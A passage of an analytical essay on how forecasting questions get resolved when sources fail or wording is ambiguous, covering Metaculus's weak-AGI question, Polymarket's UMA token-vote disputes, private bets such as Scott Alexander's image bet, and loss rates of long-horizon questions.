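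### Replacing a source with its equivalent

If Metaculus administrators judge a resolution source to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, by default they try to replace it with a "functional equivalent". This can happen even while the source is still publishing, if they judge it obsolete or inadequate. A question's author can override the default by writing that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source is unavailable, or that it depends only on what the named source publishes.

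The rule works well when there is one obvious successor, such as a ministry that takes over a statistic from an agency it has absorbed, but it doesn't specify how to choose between two. "Functional" could mean using the same method, having the same official standing, or having closely matched the old source in the past, and these criteria can favor different successors. For October's price index, the Treasury's number is the most official, but it is an extrapolation that contains no October prices. An economist who had collected prices from shops that month would have actual October prices but no official standing.

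The best test of a replacement source is probably whether it agrees with the original's past data, where that can be checked. For example, a resolver choosing between two successors to Papers with Code could compare each one's records for 2024 with the old site's tables, and prefer the one that matches. This doesn't help if both successors copied those tables from the archive, because both will match and they may still disagree about later results.

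By the time an administrator has to choose a replacement source, the figure from each candidate source is usually known, so choosing the source amounts to choosing the answer. An honest administrator may still pick the better source, but forecasters on the losing side have reason to be suspicious.

Dealers in inflation swaps, contracts whose payments depend on the price index, had this problem in November 2025. *The CPI Quandary* (2025), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, describes two fallbacks. Clearing houses used ISDA's own formula, while swaps that didn't go through a clearing house typically used the Treasury's method first. Two contracts on the same index could therefore settle on different October values. ISDA recommended the Treasury's method for all new trades from 28 November. Nobody yet held a position in those trades, and ISDA's working group expected any of the options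 to be neutral for prices. Forecasters on an old question lack this advantage because they have already committed themselves.

People who adopt the same substitute can still end up with different figures later. CRSP (2025), a provider of financial data to researchers, put the Treasury's October number into its database but will replace it if a revised figure appears, which the Treasury will not do.

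### Asking about the source or about the fact

Metaculus distinguishes questions about what an organisation will announce from questions about the truth, for which the source is only an acceptable approximation. Its example of the first kind is the number of electoral votes "according to the Electoral College", and its example of the second is the number of COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC". It is often unclear from the wording which kind the author meant.

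The difference matters most when the source fails. A question about whether the BLS would publish a US unemployment rate for October 2025 by the end of January 2026 resolves No, and that answer is correct and informative. A question about whether the BLS would *report* a rate above 4.3% for that month also resolves No if we read it literally, but that No could mislead later readers, as with OpenAI's persuasion score. A question about what rate the BLS would report has no number to resolve to, so it would naturally be annulled.

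A question about whether unemployment *was* above 4.3% has a true answer, but nobody measured it. The closest substitute is a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimate of 4.36%, reported in MNI's *Chicago Fed Sees Marginal U/E Rate Rise In Oct*. That points to Yes, but a small error would reverse it, so Ambiguous seems fairer. If the threshold had been 6%, the same estimate would have been enough to resolve the question as No. A question about the fact can therefore be resolved without its source if the outcome isn't close to the threshold.

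Questions about whether data will be published tend to resolve more cleanly. On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, *Next BLS jobs report during government shutdown?* resolved No two days after the government reopened. Such questions can still be unclear if the source publishes only part of what people expected. *CPI data released for October 2025?*, also on Manifold, was to resolve Yes if the BLS officially released "the October 2025 CPI data" by the end of January. In December the BLS released October values for the few indexes that don't depend on surveys. Most people would call that a No, but someone holding Yes could argue otherwise.

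Asking whether a figure will pass a threshold calls for a different forecast from asking whether a particular source will report that it has, and the difference grows with the horizon. If a source has a 3% chance of closing each year, it has a 74% chance of surviving ten years and a 54% chance of surviving twenty. Someone who is certain that the figure will pass the threshold in twenty years should therefore give only 54% to the claim that this source will report it, unless the question allows a replacement. Readers who mistake that for a forecast about the figure itself will think the forecaster is unsure.

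If a question about the fact becomes void when the data are missing, forecasters can ignore the risk of a gap only if the gap is unrelated to the outcome. The October 2025 gap was largely unrelated, because a lack of funding caused it. But if a government stopped publishing unemployment figures whenever they were bad, the questions that still resolved would mostly be about good months, and forecasters who always expected good news would look more accurate than they were.

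## What became of one long-running question about general AI?

Most of the problems described so far have affected a single Metaculus question, number 3479. Anthony (2020) opened the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020 and set it to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus counted 1,674 forecasters in August 2025, and the question had 565 comments by the end of October. Journalists have treated its median forecast as a date for something much broader than passing four tests. The Decoder, an AI news site, presented it as a forecast of human-like AI.

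### Four tests and one system

The question originally had a grander title. In that earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the author conceded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to define and said he wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks. He settled on a single software system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

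- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, or on a comparable data set where people score that well;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
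- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", a condition the author included to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test. A unified system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing. This was a demanding condition in 2020, because the programs that played Atari games couldn't produce text and the ones that produced text couldn't process images.

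The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, much like the Resolution Councils that Metaculus now appoints for some questions.

### A prize that had already ended

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The judge can bring up any subject, so for decades people regarded passing as strong evidence of general intelligence. The Loebner Prize turned the test into a yearly contest in 1991. It gave a bronze medal to the best program and reserved silver for one that fooled half the judges, which none ever did. Early critics included Shieber (1993), who argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the contest had no clear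 purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the contest's format from archived pages. The 2018 final had four judges, four programs and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. The last Loebner Prize contest, which had no judges, took place in 2019, before Anthony opened his question in January 2020.

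The end of the Loebner Prize did not make the criterion meaningless, since it requires a test *of the type* that would win silver, and anyone could stage one. Metaculus' rule about functional equivalents supports this reading. The end of the prize was a bigger problem for a question about the medal itself, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which opened two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031 and put only 0.5% on a date after 2100, the nearest available answer to "never". Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021, 33 days after it opened. Under the present rules, annulment seems to fit better, because the question assumed that the contest would continue.

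The word "reliably" is also a problem. If judges couldn't tell a program from a person, it would fool each judge half the time. Its chance of fooling at least two judges out of four would be 11/16, or 69%, so even a perfect imitation of a human would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. The LessWrong author suspected this, and didn't know how the organisers allowed for it.

AI systems have since done very well in shorter tests. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was the human. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to act human, and people picked it 73% of the time. If four Loebner judges had each had a 73% chance of being fooled, the model would have won silver in about 94% of contests.

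But Loebner judges had five times as long, and the LessWrong author considered the Loebner test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The creator of the 2018 bronze winner pointed out that too much ability is also a weak point, since a contestant who knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. The LessWrong author thought that extra training or even good instructions could fix this, but that a standard model would fail. So passing requires somebody to hold the test and somebody to prepare a model for it, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do either.

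Several other questions depend on the same test. One is Metaculus question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed and awaiting resolution, and it is unclear whether or how Metaculus has since resolved it. Because nobody was holding the test, a No would be hard to interpret, and a Yes would mean accepting a substitute such as the five-minute experiment.

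Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) has a worse problem. Its 41 forecasters expect AGI 1.3 years after the silver test is passed, but if nobody can date that event, there is nothing to count from. A newer question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), defines its own test instead of relying on a contest, though someone would still have to organise that test. Its 175 forecasters had a median of 10 May 2029.

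### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Researchers proposed the challenge hoping that a program would need common sense to get such sentences right. But programs did well by picking up statistical patterns in the wording, and Winogrande is a larger collection meant to make this harder. That is presumably why the question requires a robust version of the challenge.

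According to a summary by Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on 14 February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. He credited three models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 came out in 2020, a few months after the question opened, which seems early for a score of 90% on the robust version of the Winograd schema test. It hardly matters now which model passed first, because current ones are far better at interpreting text, and few people would argue that Winograd schemas are keeping the question open. People do dispute whether passing the test shows common sense.

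The SAT criterion tested mathematical reasoning and the ability to read diagrams and formulas from a page. The College Board, which runs the SAT, has since replaced the paper exam with a digital one. The criterion can still be used, because the question specifies which years' exams to use and old papers are easy to find.

The question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit makes sense for a program trained to do mathematics problems, but general models learn from an enormous amount of internet text, where old SAT papers and their solutions have circulated for years. It would be surprising if a leading model had seen fewer than ten, and outsiders usually can't check. Read literally, the criterion may therefore exclude every leading model, although all of them can do the mathematics. The author wanted to rule out memorised answers, and a resolver could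 do that by giving the model new problems of the same kind, but that would be a different test from the one in the text.

### All 24 rooms

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s game in which the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets no feedback until it has completed a long series of correct moves, and one that presses buttons at random scores nothing. The game was therefore a standard test of whether a machine can explore an unfamiliar place and learn from little experience.

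Specialised programs have made progress. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that teaches itself skills such as crossing a room or going down a ladder and then chooses among them. It got the best results so far on ten of the hardest Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Montezuma's Revenge was one of the games in which it improved most.

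Results like these don't show whether the criterion has been met. Researchers usually report an agent's score, which doesn't show how many of the 24 rooms it has visited. They have also commonly trained Atari agents on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, while the 100-hour limit allows only 21.6 million.

Wayfarer also can't take the SAT. General models struggled with playing games instead. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games, giving it only the screen and a list of available actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly identified fetching the key as its goal but consistently failed to carry out the moves. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

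A current model could also try to pass by writing a program like Wayfarer, training it on the game and reporting on its progress. The author probably didn't consider this in 2020, and the criteria don't cover it. One can argue that this is a general system using its abilities, as a person might use a calculator, or that it is the bundle of separate programs that the word "unified" was supposed to exclude.

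### Have the criteria been met?

The case that the question's criteria have been met in substance rests on its author's aim, which was to learn when one system would combine conversation, common sense, mathematics and learning in a new environment. One of today's leading models can do the first three and discuss its work, which covers most of what "unified" meant. For the fourth, ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence than an old game whose walkthroughs are all over the internet. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, where the player has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human.

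However, the criteria require one system to achieve particular results, and nobody has shown that any system achieves them all. The three models in Mollick's list don't count as one system. The five-minute experiment was not a Loebner final, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that Astra has the precise control that GPT-4o lacked. Traders took this view in a related Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One bought No because of "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement. Another refused to bet because the market was to resolve by agreement among industry experts, whom the trader considered biased.

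Public claims about AGI don't resolve the question. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." The question accepts a credible statement from a developer like OpenAI, but the developer must state that its system can meet the question's own criteria. As the AGI Society points out, neither man specified a definition or a test.

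The second case is stronger, going by the question's wording. The first is a good argument that the question no longer measures what its author cared about, but people have been forecasting on the written criteria since 2020. OpenAI or a rival could probably remove much of the disagreement in a few weeks by running the Atari game and a 25-minute Turing test on one model and publishing the results. Someone would still have to rule on the training-data limit.

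### What the forecast date measures

According to The Decoder, the community's median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. The Loebner Prize was defunct throughout, so the change must mostly reflect how fast people thought AI was improving. The median then moved later, to 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025, although AI had become much more capable in the meantime. Part of this delay is ordinary updating, since people had expected a qualifying system by about then and none had appeared.

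It is hard to tell how much of the remaining wait is for AI to improve and how much is for someone to test it. Suppose one forecaster thought in late October 2025 that AI could already do everything on the list, but that there was only a 30% chance each year of someone proving it with a single system. The chance that nobody has done so after *t* years is 0.7 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after 1.94 years, in early October 2027. Another forecaster might have thought that AI would gain the last of the abilities in October 2027 and that its developers would demonstrate them immediately. Both would have given almost exactly the community's median, although only the second forecast depends on further AI progress.

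The rule for dating the resolution is also ambiguous. The question resolves to the day when the system "and its capabilities" first became public, even if the judges decide only later that it qualifies. If someone tests a 2026 model in 2028 and it passes, the answer could be 2026. On that reading, delays in testing barely affect the date, provided that somebody eventually runs the tests and the model is still available. But on a stricter reading, "its capabilities" could mean the four results, which would make the answer 2028. A late date would also make the gap look too short in a linked question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. The median forecast on that question, from 332 people, is 32.8 months.

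Commenters give reasons but no percentages. The Manifold trader who bet on No was mainly concerned with whether one system could do everything. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a stricter Turing test lasting at least two hours, a trader conceded that the GPT-4.5 experiment was much shorter but called it strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or very soon. Yet the market's expected year has been as late as 2038, while Metaculus' median for a similar test was July 2028 when the market opened. A market's average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but pessimism about AI's ability to hold a conversation can't easily explain a ten-year gap. For question 3479, any delay from the Turing test probably now depends mostly on whether anyone will run it, while any delay from the Atari requirement still depends at least partly on AI's ability.

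## Who decides when the wording no longer settles the matter?

Disputes over Question 3479 go to its author and two AI experts he chooses. Few questions have such a panel. When readers disagree about the wording, the decision usually falls to platform staff, to a vote of cryptocurrency token holders, or, in a private bet, to an arbiter both sides accept. These arrangements differ in who bears the loss from a wrong ruling and whether anyone can get it reversed.

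### Staff rulings at Metaculus

A forecaster who finds a Metaculus question unclear can alert the administrators in a comment, and they may publish a clarification while the question is open. According to Metaculus, this is most appropriate when the question has just opened, when its criteria conflict, or when the clarification fills a gap without changing the meaning much. Changing the meaning is unfair to earlier forecasters, so a flaw found in the sixth year of a ten-year question is much harder to repair than one found in the first week.

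Forecasters can still object after an administrator has resolved a question or closed it without a score, and administrators sometimes re-resolve it. But they demand stronger evidence for complaints about problems that nobody mentioned while the question was open. This encourages forecasters to read the wording carefully early on, but it disadvantages those who object to a problem that arose only after forecasting had ended.

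Mistaken resolutions mostly hurt forecasters. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025), which cover a contest with $30,000 in prizes, give the company "sole and absolute discretion" over resolutions. If it corrects a resolution after announcing the winners, it generally leaves the prizes and placements unchanged. A forecaster who was right may therefore get no money, and can appeal only to the organisation that made the mistake.

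Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. A council is one or more people, identified in the criteria, who choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. Councils are meant to reduce the number of Ambiguous resolutions. Forecasters have to predict the council's judgement as well as the event, but they know who will make it, unless a member becomes unavailable and Metaculus picks a replacement.

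### A vote by token holders

Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes until early 2022. That year the company settled with the US futures regulator and handed disputes to UMA, a service whose token holders vote on contested facts. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, notes that using UMA also supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules.

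The procedure in force in late November 2026, as Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs* describe it, has five steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal. Only if someone disputes that one too does the case go to a vote.
4. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and argue on the chat service Discord.
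5. Holders who have staked their tokens, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit, get 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each token counts as one vote. An answer wins if it gets 65% of all staked tokens and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the vote moves to another round.

A disputed market on Polymarket takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket can publish "additional context" for voters to consider, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent.

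In some markets, Polymarket lets only approved accounts propose an outcome, although its guide says that anyone can. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* admits only accounts that have made at least five proposals in the past six months and got more than 95% of them right. In the first month of this rule, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

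More changes may follow. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported that new markets were tentatively due to move on 2 November to rebuilt software that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources. At the end of that month, Polymarket was using Chainlink only for bets on whether a price would go up or down, which don't require anyone to interpret the wording.

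A proposer whose answer loses forfeits their bond, and half of it goes to the successful disputer. A disputer who loses also forfeits their bond. Voters who end up in the minority, or who don't vote, lose 0.1% of their staked tokens to the majority. Traders bear nearly all of the cost, because a losing position becomes worthless and Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms. There is no regular appeal after the vote, although Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA.

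UMA penalizes voters who disagree with the majority, because it defines the majority's answer as correct. In theory, voters who can't see each other's votes will each choose the answer they expect others to choose, and the truth is the obvious choice. This works well for a question like who won a football match. When a dispute is about the meaning of a word, there may be no obvious choice, and a voter might do better by guessing what the largest token holders think. Some traders already watch UMA.rocks, a pool that has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, to predict how a vote will go.

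The penalty is also small. A voter with $100,000 in staked tokens loses $100 for voting with the minority, so a $10,000 position in the disputed market would matter a hundred times as much. UMA argues that a corrupt ruling would destroy the token's value before voters could withdraw their stakes, which takes a week. That should deter them from declaring the wrong winner of an election. It protects much less well in a dispute over wording, because either ruling will look defensible and so neither is likely to lower the token's price.

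Such conflicts of interest are common. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes, so no answer could have reached 65% without support from at least one of them. None of this proves that the rulings were wrong. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who routinely bet on disputes he was helping to decide argued that people with no stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may well be right about the effort, but a trader who has bet on Yes has a reason to look for evidence that supports it.

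Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote, according to the company. A few of them are very large.

### The date of a sale and the date of the news

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by the end of 31 May 2026. The company holds more than 840,000 bitcoins and had not sold any since 2022. It sold 32 between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Trading in the contract exceeded $60 million, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026).

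Traders who had bet on Yes pointed out that the company's filing covered sales up to 4 p.m. on 31 May, so the sale had clearly happened in time. Polymarket replied in a bulletin that no statement from Strategy, public transaction data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Two users in turn proposed No, others challenged both proposals, and the case went to UMA's voters. The price of Yes fell below one cent, so traders evidently expected the bulletin to decide the vote.

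Under the bulletin's reading, a sale counts only once somebody has confirmed it, so the contract becomes about whether news of a sale will arrive before the deadline. A company that reports its sales afterwards can't produce a Yes by selling in the last few days. Here the gap was a single day, but for a question about a secret weapons programme or the cause of an epidemic, the news could come years after the event.

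UMA's voters don't always favour the stricter reading. Traders had bet on whether Israel would reach a cease-fire with Hezbollah, the militant group based in Lebanon, and in spring 2026 Israel agreed a truce with the Lebanese government. Garrick Wilhelm, a novice trader, had put $567 on No. He read the rules carefully and concluded that a deal with the government wasn't a deal with Hezbollah. But voters cast 87% of the tokens for the view that the truce covered Hezbollah, and he lost. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck on whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. A trader who knows such a market's rules still has to guess how broadly others will read them.

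### An arbiter for the cultured meat bet

Two people who bet privately can choose anyone as their judge, before or after they disagree. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell something made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They brought in an arbiter only when it had become unclear how the bet should resolve.

The strongest candidate was a chicken nugget made by Eat Just. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* records that 1880, a private members' club in Singapore, first sold it on 19 December 2020. The nugget was about 70% cultured meat, and two dishes cost about $17, so it easily met the conditions on content and price. But Eat Just was selling at a loss, and the researchers who recorded the sale tried to buy the nuggets and couldn't. By October 2021 the club had taken them off the menu because of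 production delays, though it hoped to bring them back by the end of the year.

Much then depended on the word "by". If it meant "at some point before the end of 2021", several months on a menu might have been enough. If it meant that regular sales had to be continuing at the end of the year, the October interruption could have meant that the condition was not met. It was also doubtful whether a members' club counted as a restaurant. The other candidate, SuperMeat's test kitchen, did not charge at first.

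The arbiter had to make the terms more precise as well as apply them. Even the arbiter couldn't rule out an error, which would have harmed only the loser, and the loser had nobody to appeal to. The published account doesn't name the winner.

A similar Metaculus question, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021*, caused less trouble. It had 678 forecasters and a community forecast of 73%, and it resolved Yes. Its title doesn't contain the word "regularly", so a short run on one menu could be enough to resolve it Yes.

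### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022, image generators could draw the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. A model asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected this to improve soon. A commenter called Vitor thought a real solution would need something close to general intelligence, and the two bet $100.

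Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would use the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, to generate ten images for each of five fixed descriptions. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

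Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. In his view, Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes correctly: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, head of the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the images. They accepted only the cat. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* lists their complaints that no llama had a bell on its tail, nobody in the basketball pictures was recognisably a farmer, and most of the balls weren't red. Alexander agreed to wait for the full three years. The terms had set the test for 2025, so a success in 2022 would not strictly have won the bet, though it would have been strong evidence about who was going to win.

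The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether a model had won "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. In January 2024, Surge tested two newer models, and the better one got two of five scenes right, so the question resolved No. A forecast of 90% received a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Some forecasters had probably overestimated the models, but the angry comments on prediction markets were about Chen and his standards.

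By Alexander's own count, another Google model got three out of five in December 2024. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling and got no answer, so he let the bet run to its end. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o got all five. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, saying he was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

That remark shows how much the bet still depended on judgement, despite its fixed descriptions and numerical threshold. The judgement didn't affect the result, because the score would still have been four out of five without the basketball. If the model had scored exactly three, the $100 would have depended on Gwern's view of colour. The bet ended well partly because both sides had accepted a judge in advance, but mostly because the models had improved so much that the judge had little to decide.

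Gwern's ruling settled the $100 bet, but people still disagreed about what the result meant, and Vitor's question about understanding remained open. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, granted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that AI had mastered composition in general. Alexander reported that 4o failed on a harder description, of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

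### When the literal wording won

Tradesports settled its North Korean missile contract as "no" because the Pentagon never confirmed the launch. Matt Bonner, a spokesman for Tradesports, said the exchange had tried many times to get direct confirmation. He argued that the source of confirmation is part of what people are trading, and that traders must know a contract's rules before they place an order.

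This defence of the ruling is reasonable, and stronger than Polymarket's in the Bitcoin case, where the headline question was about selling, not confirmation. Overruling the text would have taken money from any trader who had noticed the clause and bet that the Pentagon would stay silent. But the contract made its outcome depend on the Pentagon, which had never agreed to that role.

The other case is a Metaculus question about a "Democratic majority in the US Senate", part of the 20/20 Insight Prediction Contest. After the 2020 elections, each side had 50 seats. The Democrats controlled the chamber because the vice president breaks ties, and people informally called this a majority. But the criteria required Democrats to "hold 51 seats or more", and the vice president doesn't hold a seat, so the question resolved No.

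Suppose a forecaster gave Democrats a 30% chance of winning at least 51 seats and a 25% chance of winning exactly 50 along with the vice presidency. She would have forecast 30% and received a Brier score of 0.09 if she had read the criteria, but 55% and a score of 0.30 if she had gone by the question's title, with the same beliefs about the election. This difference rewards careful reading, which is defensible in a contest. But anyone who took the average forecast as the chance of Democratic control would have been misled, and no ruling after the election could have helped them.

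The contest had a better appeal procedure than most. In ambiguous cases, its administrators had to consult at least three independent advisers who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses or who had made which forecast. The No resolution stood, but nobody could suspect the advisers of protecting their own positions, as people can with UMA's voters.

### Judges over a long horizon

Chen became unreachable during a three-year, $100 bet. Over decades, a judge may die, retire, lose interest or develop a conflict of interest. If each of three panel members has an independent 3% chance per year of becoming unavailable, the chance that all three can still serve is 40% after ten years and 16% after twenty. A rule for replacing judges keeps the panel running, but the replacements may read the question differently from the judges forecasters had in mind.

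An institution can outlast its members and still change how it decides. In about five years, Polymarket moved from staff rulings to token votes, then restricted who may propose answers and rebuilt the software. UMA's protection against corrupt votes also depends on its token being valuable on the day of the vote, which is reasonable to assume for a market closing next month but can't be guaranteed for one closing in 2045.

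Later judges also lack knowledge that everyone had when the question opened. In 2022, some image models would not draw people, so Alexander and Vitor agreed that robots could stand in for the humans in their five scenes. By January 2024 models could draw people, so the agreement no longer mattered. Someone judging in 2040 from the five descriptions alone would see no reason to accept a robot as a farmer, and might reject early images that both bettors would have allowed.

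Question writers can avoid fixing a definition decades too early by asking about a particular person's opinion. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 169 participants included experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Question 51 is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

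For this question, Bostrom can consider abilities that nobody had thought to test in 2022, whereas question 3479 depends on a chatbot contest and an Atari game. Announcements from people who sell AI, such as those Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman made in September 2026, also don't affect this question.

But AGI could exist without Bostrom affirming it. He might be ill, decide that the term has become useless, or not comment before the deadline. A forecast of 9% could come from someone who gives AGI a 9% chance and is sure that Bostrom would acknowledge it, or from someone who gives AGI an 18% chance and sees a 50% chance that he would acknowledge it in time. And if he says something like "by some definitions, we already have it", somebody else will have to decide whether that counts as affirming.

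## How often are long questions lost, and what does the loss do to scores and rewards?

A question is lost if it never produces a scorable answer, because the resolver annuls it, calls it Ambiguous or never decides. No known study measures how the share of lost questions changes with the horizon. Most published counts mix lost questions with questions that aren't due yet, and the one careful check covers only questions that ran for up to about three months.

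### What the published counts measure

The question about Nick Bostrom and AGI is one of 172 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Only 22% of the questions are in this group mostly because of the dates the organisers chose, with the next wave due in 2030. The institute's summary of the results can't be used to calculate a loss rate, because it leaves out questions that were due by mid-2025 but failed to resolve.

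In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, but doesn't say how many of the other 42 had failed and how many weren't due yet. The share lost by then could be from zero to 38%, though the top of that range is implausible because the six-year questions hadn't reached their resolution dates.

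Some questions are lost because nobody resolves them, and a count of annulments would miss these. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus. A user who had written many of them said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so and had stopped replying. Those 40 would be 15% of the collection, although somebody may have resolved them since.

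One missing resolution can matter in a set this small. Five of Dillon's questions asked for the date of an event that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then. Two had resolved, a success rate of 40%. Comments on a third suggested it should have resolved too, which would raise the rate to 60%.

The best-documented loss rate comes from questions that an AI system wrote. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that their company, FutureSearch, built to write and resolve questions in bulk. It drafted 14,073 questions in autumn 2025 and kept the 1,499 that passed its checks for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December. In January, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Anthropic's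 Claude Opus 4.5 handled the cases where they disagreed.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and annulled three. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the full set should have been annulled, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because their method starts by treating every rate as equally likely.

Unavailable data caused all three failures. In one case, the US government shutdown stopped the data collection after the question had opened. In the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed had never published the figures the question needed, so those questions were broken from the day they opened.

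The automated resolver made four errors on the same 100 questions: one false Yes, one false No, and two answers to questions that the expert annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate its error rate at 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). It annulled only five questions across the full set, whereas the expert's rate would imply about 45. The Gemini copies alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the resolver missed flawed questions, rather than that the questions were good.

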